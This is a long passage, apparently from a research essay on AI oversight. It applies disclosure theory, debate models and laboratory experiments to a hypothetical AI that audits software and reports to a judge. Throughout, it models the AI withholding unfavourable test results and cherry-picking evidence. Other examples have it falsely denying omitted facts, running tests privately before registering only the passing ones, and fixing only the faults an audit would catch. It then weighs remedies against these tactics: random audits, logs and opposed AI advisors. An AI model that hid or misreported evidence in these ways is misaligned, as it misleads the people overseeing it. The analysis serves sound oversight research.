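A rule that forces the AI to show exactly three results changes nothing in the ten-test example, because the AI would show three anyway. Farina and colleagues make the same point about their larger samples. Even when advisors had only one ball and often withheld it, simulating compulsory disclosure left the correlation at 0.32, or raised it to 0.34 if judges also interpreted the evidence better. Part of the reason is that deception-averse advisors sometimes withheld an A from a yellow urn, so withholding had itself been informative.

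A random audit stops the AI from choosing which tests the judge sees, and with three tests it cuts the loss from 97% to 75%. The judge has to draw the tests from a complete list that the AI can't edit, such as the log described earlier. The AI also mustn't know in advance which tests the judge will draw, or it could fix only the faults those tests would reveal. A naive judge benefits most, because taking the results at face value is correct when they come from a random sample.

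Registering the tests in advance has a similar effect. If the AI must name three tests before running them and then report all three results, three passes again raise the judge's belief to 0.80. Registration fails if the AI can run tests privately first and register only the ones that passed, so the judge still needs some record of earlier runs.

The judge could also have a right to demand particular facts. Farina and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who asks candidates about specific parts of their work history instead of letting them choose what to emphasise. A judge who knows the subject can ask for the tests that bad software is most likely to fail. But taking away the advisor's choice does not always help. In theory, judges in the urn experiment learn more from the best three of ten balls than from three unselected balls. Similarly, the three tests the AI chose out of four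 were slightly better than a random three.

Letting the AI show more always helps a judge who has time to read it and interprets it correctly. If the AI could show eight passes, the loss would fall to 43%, almost the same as with all ten results. When the judge has little time, Farina and colleagues suggest requiring a summary in a fixed format, like a nutrition label. Someone then has to verify the summary, and it inevitably leaves things out.

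### When the judge doesn't know what to ask

All of these remedies require the judge to have a list of the possible evidence, or at least to know what kind of fact to ask for. Dziuda gives the example of an investor who doesn't know the details of two investments and also doesn't realise that one offers a tax break. The investor can't ask about the tax break, and randomly checking the characteristics they do know about will never reveal it.

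Suppose the software passes all ten tests, but the AI has noticed that the software's licence forbids commercial use. The judge could audit every test and still miss this. The judge could ask whether there is anything else worth knowing, but the AI can falsely answer "no" without consequence unless someone can later discover and penalise the omission. A language model that leaves a fact out of a summary puts its reader in the same position, and so can an argument too long to read in full.

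An opponent that knows about the licence can point it out, and the judge can then check it, even without having thought of licences beforehand. But the opponent has to produce the missing fact, because merely suspecting that there is one can mislead the judge. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled two opposed parties who each choose what evidence to show a court. When one party could also cross-examine the other to persuade the court that the other had withheld evidence, the court's decisions became worse unless there were appropriate safeguards.

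## What an opponent adds when the evidence already exists

The opponent that knew about the licence helped a judge who would never have asked about one. Milgrom and Roberts found that such help can be enough for a judge to reach the full-information decision, the one the judge would make with all the facts, even if the judge infers nothing from an advisor's silence. This holds if, whatever the facts are and whatever wrong decision the judge might be about to make, at least one advisor prefers the full-information decision to the wrong one and can prove the facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise this condition as requiring that in each state some advisor wants that state to be known.

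If the judge is about to make a wrong decision, some advisor would prefer the right one and could bring it about by proving the facts. Staying silent can't be that advisor's best plan, so the wrong decision can't be part of an equilibrium. The judge only has to believe proof when an advisor presents it.

In the five-score audit, suppose an opponent also knows the score and can prove it, and the opponent's reward falls as the rating rises. A naive judge gives a 3 when nobody supplies proof. The AI proves the score if it is 4 or 5, and the opponent proves it if it is 1 or 2. If the score is 3, both may stay silent, but then the judge's 3 is correct. The naive judge's loss therefore falls from 1 to 0.

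Neither advisor cares about accuracy. When the score is 4, the AI would prefer a 5 and the opponent a 1. It is enough that the AI prefers a 4 to anything lower and the opponent prefers a 4 to anything higher.

This also holds when statements are vague. If the score is 2 and the AI says only "at least 2", the opponent can add "at most 2", and only one score fits both statements. The judge doesn't need to know how common each score is or which advisor wants which rating. This is why Milgrom and Roberts say that sufficiently opposed interests reduce the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

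In another case, the judge is trying to serve the advisors themselves. Suppose a manager wants the decision that gives two departments the highest combined benefit. Any other decision must leave at least one department worse off, so that department has a reason to prove the facts.

### Rivals who are not opponents

Adding advisors doesn't help a naive judge if every advisor benefits from the same mistake. If the score is 2 and two AIs both have the goal of a high rating, both stay silent because the judge then gives a 3. A hundred such AIs would also stay silent, and the judge's loss would still be 1.

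Commercial rivals can be in this position too. Suppose two companies sell competing programs that use the same library, and both know the library has a serious flaw. A buyer who knew this would buy neither program. A naive buyer who hears nothing picks one at random, so each company has an even chance of a sale if both stay silent and no chance if either reveals the flaw. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in settings without sufficient opposition, competition must be combined with scepticism. A sceptical buyer would assume the library was flawed until somebody proved otherwise.

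Even an opponent whose payoff is exactly the reverse of the AI's may not be enough. In the three-module example, the AI gains 3 points if the judge repairs B when the flaw is in A, C when it is in B, or A when it is in C. Suppose an opponent loses whatever the AI gains, and the judge repairs A if both advisors are silent. If the flaw is in C, the opponent will prove it, because silence would give the AI its 3 points. But if the flaw is in B, the AI gains nothing whether the judge repairs A or B, so neither advisor has any reason to speak. The judge knows that silence could mean the flaw is in A or B but can only guess which, and so repairs the wrong module a third of the time overall. A small reward for proving the flaw would restore full disclosure. The outcome depends on whether somebody gains from correcting each possible mistake, and opposition to the AI doesn't guarantee this.

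### Refuting instead of proving

So far the advisors have been able to prove the whole truth. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked how much less proof would be enough. They looked for rules the judge can use to infer the full truth while knowing very little about what the advisors want or how they behave. When the judge knows only that the advisors' preferences conflict, such rules work with surprisingly little proof.

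In one version of the audit, nobody can prove the exact score. Each advisor can only rule out one score of its choice, for example by proving that the score is not 4. A lone AI that wants a high rating will rule out a 1 whenever it can, so the judge learns only whether the score is 1 and has an average loss of 1.

Now suppose the AI claims a score without proof and the opponent replies. The judge accepts the AI's claim unless the opponent disproves it, in which case the judge accepts whatever score the opponent names. If the AI claims a 5 when the score is 3, the opponent disproves the 5 and names a 1. The AI would have done better by claiming the 3, which the opponent can't disprove. The AI therefore tells the truth at every score, and the judge's loss is 0.

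The rule also works if the AI wants a low rating and the opponent a high one, so the judge doesn't have to know which advisor wants which. If the first speaker lies, the second can always refute the lie and name either the true score or one it prefers. The second speaker therefore does at least as well as it would with the true score, and because their interests are opposed, the first does no better than it would with the true score.

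An opponent helps when evidence can only count against a claim. Software tests, for example, can reveal faults but can't prove that there are none. If the opponent would know about any fault and could demonstrate it, the AI's unsupported claim that there are none becomes credible when the opponent doesn't refute it. Irving and colleagues describe a similar situation when they claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But this works only if the opponent can refute every false claim the AI would want to make. If a fault appears only on hardware that the opponent doesn't have, the AI can safely deny it.

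The order of speaking can also matter, a question that *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) had already examined. In this version of the audit, the opponent can rule out only one score, so it has to hear the AI's claim first. If both instead submit their evidence at the same time, with the AI ruling out a 1 and the opponent ruling out a 5 whenever they can, the judge can't tell a 2, a 3 and a 4 apart, and the average loss is 0.4.

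### Advisors who may have no evidence

An opponent that lacks the evidence can't correct anything. To see how much this matters, we can again assume that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each advisor has evidence with probability 0.75. An advisor with evidence can prove the exact score or pretend to have none.

In *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence*, Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) developed this model for panels of biased experts. Each expert has a quality, which is the chance of knowing the right decision, and an agenda, which is the decision the expert wants whatever the facts. In *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017) then let the experts' chances of having evidence be correlated and asked which panel a judge should choose.

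With no advisor, the judge estimates 0.5 and has an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083.

With one advisor that wants a high estimate, the judge answers silence with 1/3, as derived earlier, and the AI hides any score below that. Two cases produce the loss:

- A quarter of the time, the AI has no evidence and the score could be anything. The average squared error around 1/3 is then 1/12 + (1/2 − 1/3)² = 1/9.
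- Another quarter of the time (3/4 × 1/3), the AI is hiding a score between 0 and 1/3. The average squared error is then (1/3)²/3 = 1/27.

The total is 1/4 × 1/9 + 1/4 × 1/27 = 1/27, or 0.037.

With two opposed advisors, the judge answers 0.5 when both are silent. When they have the evidence, the AI proves scores above 0.5 and the opponent proves scores below it. Each score is therefore proved by only one of the advisors, and that advisor has the evidence three quarters of the time. In the remaining quarter, the score could be anything and the average squared error is 1/12, so the loss is 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/48, or 0.021. The loss is the same whether or not the two advisors have the same evidence, because they never prove the same score.

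With two advisors on the same side, the loss depends heavily on whether their evidence is shared or independent. If they share their evidence, the second never has anything that the first lacks, and the loss stays at 0.037. If their evidence is independent, both lack it only 1/16 of the time, so together they act like one advisor that has evidence with probability 15/16. The threshold formula then gives 1/5, so they hide only scores below 0.2. The loss is 1/16 × (1/12 + 0.3²) + 15/16 × 1/5 × (1/5)²/3 = 1/75, or about 0.013.

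The table adds a naive judge, who always answers 0.5 when nothing is disclosed, and two opposing advisors that can both read the same two independent sources.

| Advisors | Judge who reads silence correctly | Naive judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| One | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Two on the same side, shared evidence | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Two on the same side, independent evidence | 0.013 | 0.044 |
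| Two opposed, one source each (shared or independent) | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Two opposed, both reading two independent sources | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With one advisor, the loss is 0.037. Of this, 0.021 would remain even if the AI disclosed everything it had, because it sometimes has no evidence. The other 0.016 comes from withholding. An opponent removes all of the loss from withholding and none of the rest. A second advisor on the AI's side with an independent source removes much of the loss from missing evidence, because it wants to prove the same scores as the AI. It also reduces withholding somewhat, because silence from both advisors is less likely to mean that they have no evidence. An opponent with its own source wants to prove the other scores, so the loss is 0.021 whether or not its source is independent of the AI's.

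The complete log of tests described earlier also brought the loss down to 0.021. The log works only if the judge assumes the worst when an AI ran a test and didn't report the result, whereas an opponent helps a naive judge as much as a sceptical one. A naive judge should prefer an opponent even to a same-side advisor with an independent source, but a judge who draws the right conclusion from silence should prefer that advisor.

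The last row shows why an opponent should have access to the AI's own sources. If two opposed advisors each read a different source, a low score that only the AI found can stay hidden. Letting both read both sources cuts the loss from 0.021 to 0.005. This would not help two advisors on the same side, because both want to prove the same scores.

### How different the second source has to be

Real advisors' evidence usually falls between fully shared and fully independent. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe two experts who run separate tests on the same data, so both fail if the data are too poor for any test to work. They proved that, for any given quality, the judge should choose opposed experts when the correlation is above a certain level and experts with the same agenda when it is below that level.

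In the example, the dividing line is where both advisors lack evidence 1/9 of the time, which means that when one lacks evidence, the other does too 44% of the time. This figure would be 25% if their evidence were independent and 100% if they shared the same evidence. Two copies of one model that read the same files are probably close to 100%, so a judge who can use two copies should have them argue opposite sides.

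At the other extreme, suppose the sources complement each other so well that at least one advisor always has the evidence. Two advisors on the same side then reveal everything to a sceptical judge. If both are silent, the judge knows at least one of them is hiding a score, and unraveling works as it did with a single advisor known to have the evidence.

When the advisors' evidence is independent, two advisors on the same side are better than two opposed advisors at every level of quality in this example. If each advisor lacks evidence with probability *u*, the loss is *u*²/[3(1 + *u*)²] for the same-side pair and *u*/12 for the opposed pair. The first is smaller whenever 4*u* is less than (1 + *u*)², which is true for every *u* below 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues extended this result to many other distributions of the score and to any loss that doesn't grow too steeply for large errors.

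The result can fail when scores cluster in the middle. In one of their examples, each expert has evidence half the time. The score comes from anywhere on the scale a quarter of the time and otherwise from a band around 0.5. If the band extends less than 0.135 to either side, opposed experts are better than two experts on the same side. The judge's estimate after silence then stays close to 0.5 with either panel, so two experts on the same side still hide nearly half of the scores.

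Bhattacharya and Mukherjee also found that the judge should choose experts with extreme agendas over moderate ones. An expert proves a score only if the score is closer to the expert's favourite decision than the judge's decision after silence is. So an expert whose favourite is 0.5 would prove nothing to a judge who chooses 0.5 after silence.

### Placing the burden of proof

When both advisors are silent, the judge's estimate should be 0.5 only if both were equally likely to have evidence. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who sets the compensation a defendant must pay a plaintiff. The two sides can prove what they submit but not how much they know, so unraveling fails. Shin found equilibria in which the arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple rule.

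In the 0-to-1 example, suppose the AI has evidence with probability 0.9 and its opponent with probability 0.5. If neither shows anything, the AI is more likely to be hiding something, so the judge should put the burden of proof on the AI by estimating less than 0.5. The AI hides scores below the judge's estimate *y*, so these stay unproved half the time, when the opponent lacks evidence. The opponent hides scores above *y*, so these stay unproved a tenth of the time, when the AI lacks evidence. The estimate is correct on average when 0.5*y*² = 0.1(1 − *y*)², which gives *y* = 0.31.

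The judge's loss is then 0.016. With a neutral investigator who had the same average chance of finding the evidence, 0.7, the loss would be 0.025. It would also be 0.025 if the judge listened to both advisors but answered 0.5 when both were silent. In this example, the whole advantage over the neutral investigator comes from treating silence as evidence against the better-informed side.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, reached the same conclusion about legal disputes. Shin compared an adversarial procedure, in which two opposed parties present their cases, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates. Shin showed that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can learn from contests that seem inconclusive.

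Shin (1996), a draft with the same title, traced the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. The example also shows increasing returns. With the opponent's chance fixed at 0.5, raising the AI's chance from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the loss by 0.010, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts it by 0.016. Going from 0.9 to 1 removes the remaining 0.016, because an AI that certainly has the evidence can't explain its silence by claiming to lack it. The neutral investigator's loss falls by the same 0.008 for every increase of 0.1.

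Much depends on what the investigator knows. Shin assumes the arbitrator has the average of the two parties' information. If the investigator in the example could use both advisors' sources and the sources were independent, the loss would be only 0.004. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that weighs the most favourable evidence from each side with an investigator who averages a neutral sample. In this model, producing evidence is costly and neither regime is always better.

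### When the opponent's evidence is different and disclosure is costly

In Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, any advisor with evidence knows the exact answer, so one disclosure is enough to reveal it. Often, though, each advisor's evidence is only partly informative. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models two advisors with separate, imperfect evidence about a yes-or-no fact. Either advisor may have no evidence, and each wants to push the judge's belief up or down.

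If disclosure is free, adding a second advisor, whether an ally or an opponent, does not change what the AI discloses. The AI wants its own message to leave the judge's belief as high as possible, because a higher belief will still be higher after the judge hears other evidence. The judge does gain the second advisor's evidence, so an opponent makes up for the AI's withholding only if it has the evidence the AI is hiding.

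If disclosure carries a penalty, an opponent can make the AI hide more. Suppose the AI's evidence puts the probability that the software is good at 0.6. If the AI stays silent, the judge will put it at 0.4, and the penalty for proving the higher figure is 0.15 on the same scale. A lone AI discloses because proof raises the judge's estimate by 0.2. But an AI that trusts its own evidence expects any further evidence to move the judge towards 0.6 on average. If it expects the opponent's evidence to raise the judge's estimate from 0.4 to 0.5, its own proof would add only 0.1, which is less than the penalty, so it stays silent.

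The judge then gains one advisor's evidence but loses some of the other's. Kartik and colleagues show that the judge can be worse off with two advisors, even opposed ones, than with one. Lower disclosure costs can also hurt a judge with two advisors, although they would help a judge with one. They say this qualifies Shin's case for adversarial procedures, since litigation is expensive.

When an advisor risks a penalty for hiding evidence, adding another advisor makes it disclose more. Kartik and colleagues mention one such penalty, the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. An advisor facing a penalty stays silent only if silence leaves the judge with a more favourable belief than its evidence supports. It expects the other advisor's evidence to move the judge's belief towards the truth, which makes silence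 less attractive. The judge then gains from both the new evidence and the first advisor's fuller disclosure.

### Debates that are too short

Even two fully informed opponents may not have room to show everything that matters. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled this as a "feature debate". The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know every feature each propose an answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds. The judge estimates the answer from the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins.

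The debaters are not allowed to lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by noting that the judge can check one feature per debate. If the opponent points out a lie, and the judge then checks that feature and penalises the lie, a debater has no incentive to lie.

They proved that the debate produces the right answer if the answer depends on no more than *N* features. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant features, whatever the other does, so the true answer is the best one for both to give.

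With fewer rounds, a losing debater can stall. Suppose a calculation has three steps, each with a 50% chance of reversing the sign of the result. The final sign is correct if the number of reversals is even. The honest debater could settle the question in three rounds by revealing one step in each. In a two-round debate, the honest debater can reveal only two steps, while the other spends both turns on irrelevant facts. The judge can't tell from two steps whether the total is even, so yes and no still seem equally likely. Both debaters therefore do best by proposing 0.5, which is as far from the truth as a guess made without any debate.

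Kovařík and Carey's judge is also naive in that its estimate depends only on the revealed features, not on why the debaters chose them. Suppose a program has 1,000 modules, each with a 0.1% chance of a fault, and the judge must decide whether all are sound. If there is a fault, the opponent reveals it and one round is enough. If there is none, the debaters can only point to sound modules, and the judge's estimate stays at about 37%, the probability before the debate. A sceptical judge, who expected the opponent to reveal any fault, would conclude from its failure to do so that there was none, which could save hundreds of rounds of debate.

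### Opponents who can lie at a cost

Opposed advisors who know everything will reveal it all if they can't lie, but may reveal nothing if they can lie freely. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies an intermediate case, in which a judge must choose between two options and two fully informed opponents can misreport the facts but face larger penalties for bigger lies.

Suppose the software's value is a number, and the judge should approve the software if that number is zero or higher. The AI wants approval and the opponent wants rejection. Each gains 3 by winning and loses 1 for every unit by which it misstates the value. Suppose both normally tell the truth, but this time the AI reports 1 and the opponent reports −1. If the judge sides with the AI in such cases, then whenever the true value is −1, the AI can lose 2 by lying but gain 3 by winning. If the judge sides with the opponent,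 the opponent can do the same when the true value is 1. Whichever way the judge decides, one advisor has a reason to create this disagreement by lying.

Vaccari found equilibria in which the judge always makes the right decision, but they depend on implausible beliefs. When an unexpected pair of reports arrives, the judge must believe that one advisor deliberately acted against its own interest. These equilibria fail two standard tests of whether an equilibrium's beliefs are reasonable.

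In the equilibria that survive, the judge does not always learn the full truth. Each advisor sometimes reports honestly and sometimes exaggerates in its own favour. A judge who receives conflicting recommendations knows that at least one advisor is lying, but not always which. If the advisors have similar stakes and costs and neither starts with an advantage, the judge does best to follow the more extreme report, but is sometimes wrong. In almost every state, there is still some chance that the judge learns the full truth.

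The yes-or-no decision contributes to the problem. Vaccari cites a 2009 model by Emons and Fluet in which the judge can choose any number. Both sides also exaggerate in that model, but by predictable amounts, so the judge can infer the truth from their reports.

Having the advisors report in turn also helps. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) studies this arrangement, in which the second advisor can see the first report. In the example, suppose the AI reports first. If it reports a value of zero or more, the judge approves unless the opponent reports −3 or less. When the true value is positive, such a report would cost the opponent more than the 3 it could win, so the opponent doesn't make it. When the true value is −1, reporting −3 would cost the opponent only 2, so it would make that report and win, and the AI would gain nothing by lying. The AI therefore reports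 −1, the opponent agrees, and neither incurs a cost.

The AI's report thus determines how much the opponent must do to change the outcome. Vaccari shows that a judge can also get the truth by consulting advisors privately, because they can't coordinate their lies, but this fails if they can discuss their plans beforehand. Having advisors with opposed interests report publicly, one after the other, is the only simple arrangement that leads both to tell the truth even when they can talk first.

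## Rival advisors in the laboratory

Many experiments on competing advisors use rival sellers who each know only the quality of their own product. A buyer can punish a silent seller by going elsewhere, but no seller can reveal what another is hiding. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for opposition applies only when two advisors have evidence on the same question and want different answers. In the audit, that would mean two AIs that have examined the same program, rather than one program each. These experiments can test whether competition makes advisors more open, but not whether an opponent will reveal what an advisor leaves out.

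### Rival sellers with one number each

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, added a second seller to the game that Jin and colleagues had run with one advisor. Each seller had its own secret number from 1 to 5 and could disclose it or stay silent. The judge guessed both numbers and then named a preferred seller. The computer paired the judge with that seller 75% of the time and with the other seller 25% of the time. Only the paired seller earned anything, and the judge's payoff depended only on the guess of that seller's number.

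At the University of Nottingham, 173 participants played 30 rounds in fixed roles without feedback. Some judges faced one seller and others faced two.

| | One seller | Two rival sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s disclosed | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Share of 2s disclosed | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Share of 3s disclosed | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Share of 4s disclosed | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Share of 5s disclosed | 97.1% | 98.2% |
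| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| True average of withheld numbers | 1.85 | 1.62 |

Sellers with rivals disclosed significantly more 2s, 3s and 4s. Judges barely changed their guesses about withheld numbers, even though those numbers were now lower, so they overestimated them by 0.62, compared with 0.44 without rivals. Judges guessed about the same whether or not the other seller had disclosed, although Sheth had expected that seeing one seller disclose would make them more suspicious of a seller who didn't.

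When only one of the two sellers disclosed, judges preferred that seller about 97% of the time. Even a naive judge has reason to do this, because a disclosed number is easy to report accurately.

Judges with two sellers earned significantly more. Part of the gain came from being able to choose, so Sheth also compared payoffs with both sellers counted equally, and the gain was then only weakly significant. We can make a rough comparison with the audit by combining the disclosure rates with the average guesses. The judge's quadratic loss falls from about 0.45 to 0.34, similar to the improvement with feedback in Jin and colleagues' experiment. It falls further, to about 0.24, if the judge chooses between sellers as Sheth's judges did.

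The part of the loss due to rating silence too high rises from about 0.09 to 0.13. Sheth's judges gained because they had to interpret silence less often, not because they interpreted it better.

### Rival sellers with ten facts each

Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, also found that competition increased disclosure but made buyers more naive, which offset the benefit. Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, gives detailed results from an earlier version of the study, run with 160 students at the University of Mannheim.

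A seller had an item worth between 200 and 1,000 points and knew its exact value. The seller also held ten genuine but noisy measurements of the value, with a standard deviation of 100, and could show the buyer any of them. The buyer knew there were ten. Under the payment rule, the buyer did best by bidding what they thought the item was worth. In one version each buyer faced a single seller, and in the other four buyers each chose among four sellers.

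| | One seller | Four rival sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| How far their average exceeded the true value | 75 | 46 |
| How much buyers subtracted from the average they saw | 67 | 14 |
| How far bids exceeded the true value | 6 | 25 |
| Buyer's average payoff | 40.5 | 42.7 |

Buyers with one seller allowed for selection almost perfectly on average. When buyers had four sellers, the ones they chose had overstated the value by about 39 points on average, but the buyers corrected for only 14.

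The payoffs are a weak measure of this credulity because, under the payment rule, a buyer who always bid 25 too much would earn just over 49 on average, compared with 50 for a buyer who always bid the exact value. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from individual bids that were much too high or too low. The amounts that buyers subtracted are better evidence that competition made them less careful.

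To find out why, Zhang ran new sessions in which 93 participants bid on disclosures that earlier sellers had made. In one version, participants saw disclosures, in groups of four, by sellers who had faced no competition. They chose one of the four and subtracted less than 1 point on average. The original buyers, who had seen one such seller at a time, had subtracted 57 over the corresponding rounds. The sellers had disclosed no more than before, so buyers were not simply responding to fuller disclosure.

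Zhang could not identify the cause, but Penczynski and colleagues attribute it to framing. They found that merely describing a market as competitive instead of monopolistic changed how buyers behaved. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel protected. A person who knows that two AI systems are competing for their approval might also become less careful.

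Sheth suggests that judges gained more in her experiment because their task was simpler. A judge who saw a number only had to copy it. In Zhang's experiment, the chosen seller showed all ten measurements only 36% of the time, so buyers usually had to work out how selective the seller had been. The framing result suggests that Sheth's instructions may also have helped. They used the neutral labels "S Player" and "R Player" and never mentioned sellers or competition, so judges had less reason to feel protected.

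Competition can do more harm when sellers are able to lie. In *Trust me* (2022), both buyers and sellers were worse off when sellers competed. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, attribute this to competition, which led sellers to lie more often and made buyers more credulous.

### Opponents who pay for their lies

Albertazzi and colleagues' own experiment used two advisors with directly opposed interests. A computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and the judge had to guess whether it was positive or negative. Both advisors knew the number. One earned 800 points more if the judge guessed "positive", and the other earned 800 more if the judge guessed "negative". Each privately reported a number to the judge and lost about 8.3 points for every unit by which the report differed from the truth. Comparison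 groups had the same three roles, but only the first advisor could report.

In theory, the judge can learn everything from that one advisor. The advisor loses 800 points for a lie of 96 units, and 800 points is the most it can gain. Suppose the judge guesses "positive" only if the report is at least 96. An advisor who has seen a negative number would have to lie by more than 96 units to reach that threshold, so it doesn't try. An advisor who has seen a positive number can report 96 and gain more than it loses. The judge is then always right, although the advisor has to exaggerate heavily even when the number is positive.

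The 192 participants, students at the University of Trento, did not reach this outcome, even though they played 30 rounds and saw the results of each. Judges with one advisor guessed "positive" 80% of the time when the report was above zero, however slightly.

| | One advisor | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reports | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Correct guesses | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Total cost of misreporting, in points per round | 86 | 182 |

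Adding an opponent did not significantly change judges' earnings. It lowered the three players' total earnings, mainly because two advisors were now paying to misreport instead of one. If the advisors are AI systems, their losses may not matter in themselves, but the judges' accuracy does, and it stayed about the same.

When both reports pointed the same way, judges were right 95% of the time. When the reports conflicted, they were right 49% of the time, about chance. These figures imply that the reports conflicted in nearly half of rounds. Under Vaccari's theory of costly lies, judges should follow the more extreme report if the advisors are evenly matched. But the published figures imply that this rule would have been right about 70% of the time, slightly less often than the judges were.

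Albertazzi and colleagues also planned a version in which the advisors report in turn, but they lacked the funding to run it. It would have been informative because, in Vaccari's other model, reporting in turn leads both advisors to tell the truth.

Experiments in which advisors can lie without penalty have given mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues cite one from 2015 in which judges learned more from two advisors than from one when the question had several dimensions. In two experiments from 2019 with a single dimension, a second advisor did not help. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two competing advisors consistently exaggerated, and they exaggerated more as the experiment went on.

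### Agreement and reasons

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) had participants answer maths problems from a US college entrance test, each with two possible answers. Before each problem, two participants acting as advisors saw the correct answer and told the rest which answer to choose. One advisor benefited if the rest answered correctly, and the other had conflicting interests. The participants receiving the advice didn't know which advisor was which.

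Judges who heard from two advisors did better than a control group that worked alone, even though a judge should ignore statements from advisors who can lie without penalty. The advice helped mainly because both advisors sometimes told the truth, and judges seemed to assume that two advisors who agreed must be right. This assumption would help less often if one advisor always wanted the judge to fail, because that advisor would always contradict the honest one.

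Boudreau and McCubbins also tested penalties for lying and the threat of verification. Both frequently made advisors more truthful and judges more accurate, and small penalties sometimes worked as well as large ones. In another version, the advisors exchanged reasons for their answers. They always contradicted each other and were no more truthful than before, yet judges did better than when they heard only the answers. A reason can help on a maths problem because a judge can check a step of the argument even if they couldn't solve the problem alone.

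*Competition in the Courtroom* (2009), a later study by the same two researchers, found that testimony from competing experts did not by itself bring unsophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones.

### Opponents who choose the test

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) studied advisors who couldn't lie about results but could choose how informative a test to run. A computer drew a ball from a box with three red balls and seven blue ones. The first advisor wanted the judge to guess red and could choose an accurate test, a noisy test, or none. The noisy test always reported a red ball as red, but it also reported a blue ball as red a fifth of the time. The judge saw which test the advisor had chosen and its result.

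A lone advisor does best with the noisy test, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. The judge then guesses red 44% of the time, compared with 30% under the accurate test.

In the other version, a second advisor, who wanted the judge to guess blue, saw the first result and could then run a test biased the opposite way. This test always recognised a blue ball but reported a red ball as blue a fifth of the time. If the first test shows red and the second shows blue, the ball is blue with probability 0.7, so the judge guesses blue. The first advisor now wins only 24% of the time with the noisy test, compared with 30% with the accurate one. In theory, the first advisor therefore chooses the accurate test and the judge learns the colour.

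Judges in the experiment learned more and earned more with two advisors than with one, but they learned much less than the theory predicts. First advisors used the noisy test less than lone advisors did, though it was still their most common choice. The noisy test paid them as well as the accurate one, because second advisors and judges didn't always respond in ways that would have made it unprofitable. Most of the extra information came from the second advisor's own test, and a smaller part came from the first advisor being more open.

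### Facts that one side would rather hide

Legal experiments come closer to the theory of disclosure between opponents. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) compared a procedure controlled by the parties with one controlled by the judge. Auditors enforced a rule against perjury, and a party that falsified or embellished information forfeited everything it could have earned. Parties therefore had little reason to invent facts, though they could still hide them.

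The judge-controlled procedure revealed more facts and led to more accurate decisions when a hidden fact was private to one side. The party-controlled procedure did better on both measures when the parties' information was correlated, so that one side had a clue to what the other knew. These findings fit the earlier result that an opponent can't correct an omission it knows nothing about. They also suggest that a clue can be enough, at least when the opponent can use it to bring out the rest. An AI opponent may therefore be useful even if it lacks some of the first AI's evidence, but a judge with the power to investigate may do better than an opponent that has no idea what is missing.

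Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at the cases in which the decisive facts stayed hidden. In Shin's theory, the judge should then rule against the side more likely to have had the evidence. The participants did not reason this way, and judges in the party-controlled procedure were more inclined than the others to split the disputed amount equally.

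An equal split is reasonable if both sides were equally likely to have evidence. If they were not, it can erase the advantage of rival advisors over a neutral investigator, as in the earlier example with unequally informed advisors.

The experiments therefore support only part of the theoretical claim that opposition can protect a naive judge. Competition helped most when it gave judges something they could use directly, such as an exact number, a reason they could check or two reports that agreed. A second advisor did not make judges better at interpreting silence, selected evidence or conflicting claims. None of these experiments gave two opponents the same provable fact and tested whether naive judges reached the right answer as often as sceptical ones, so the claim that an opponent can reduce a naive judge's loss to zero still rests on theory.

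## When the evidence must first be found

So far, chance has determined whether an advisor has evidence. But an AI that audits software may decide which tests to run, and that decision depends on how it expects the judge to use the results.

### Avoiding the test

Suppose the AI in the five-score audit starts out knowing no more than the judge. It can run a test that reveals the score, and the judge can't see whether it has run it.

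If the AI may keep the result to itself, it has a reason to test. A judge who expected no test would give a silent AI a 3. The AI could then test in secret, prove a 4 or a 5, and hide anything lower, for an average rating of 3.6. It would do this unless the burden of testing outweighed the gain of 0.6 rating points. Once the judge expects a test, unraveling lowers the rating for silence to 1, so the AI has to test to avoid that rating, and the judge learns every score.

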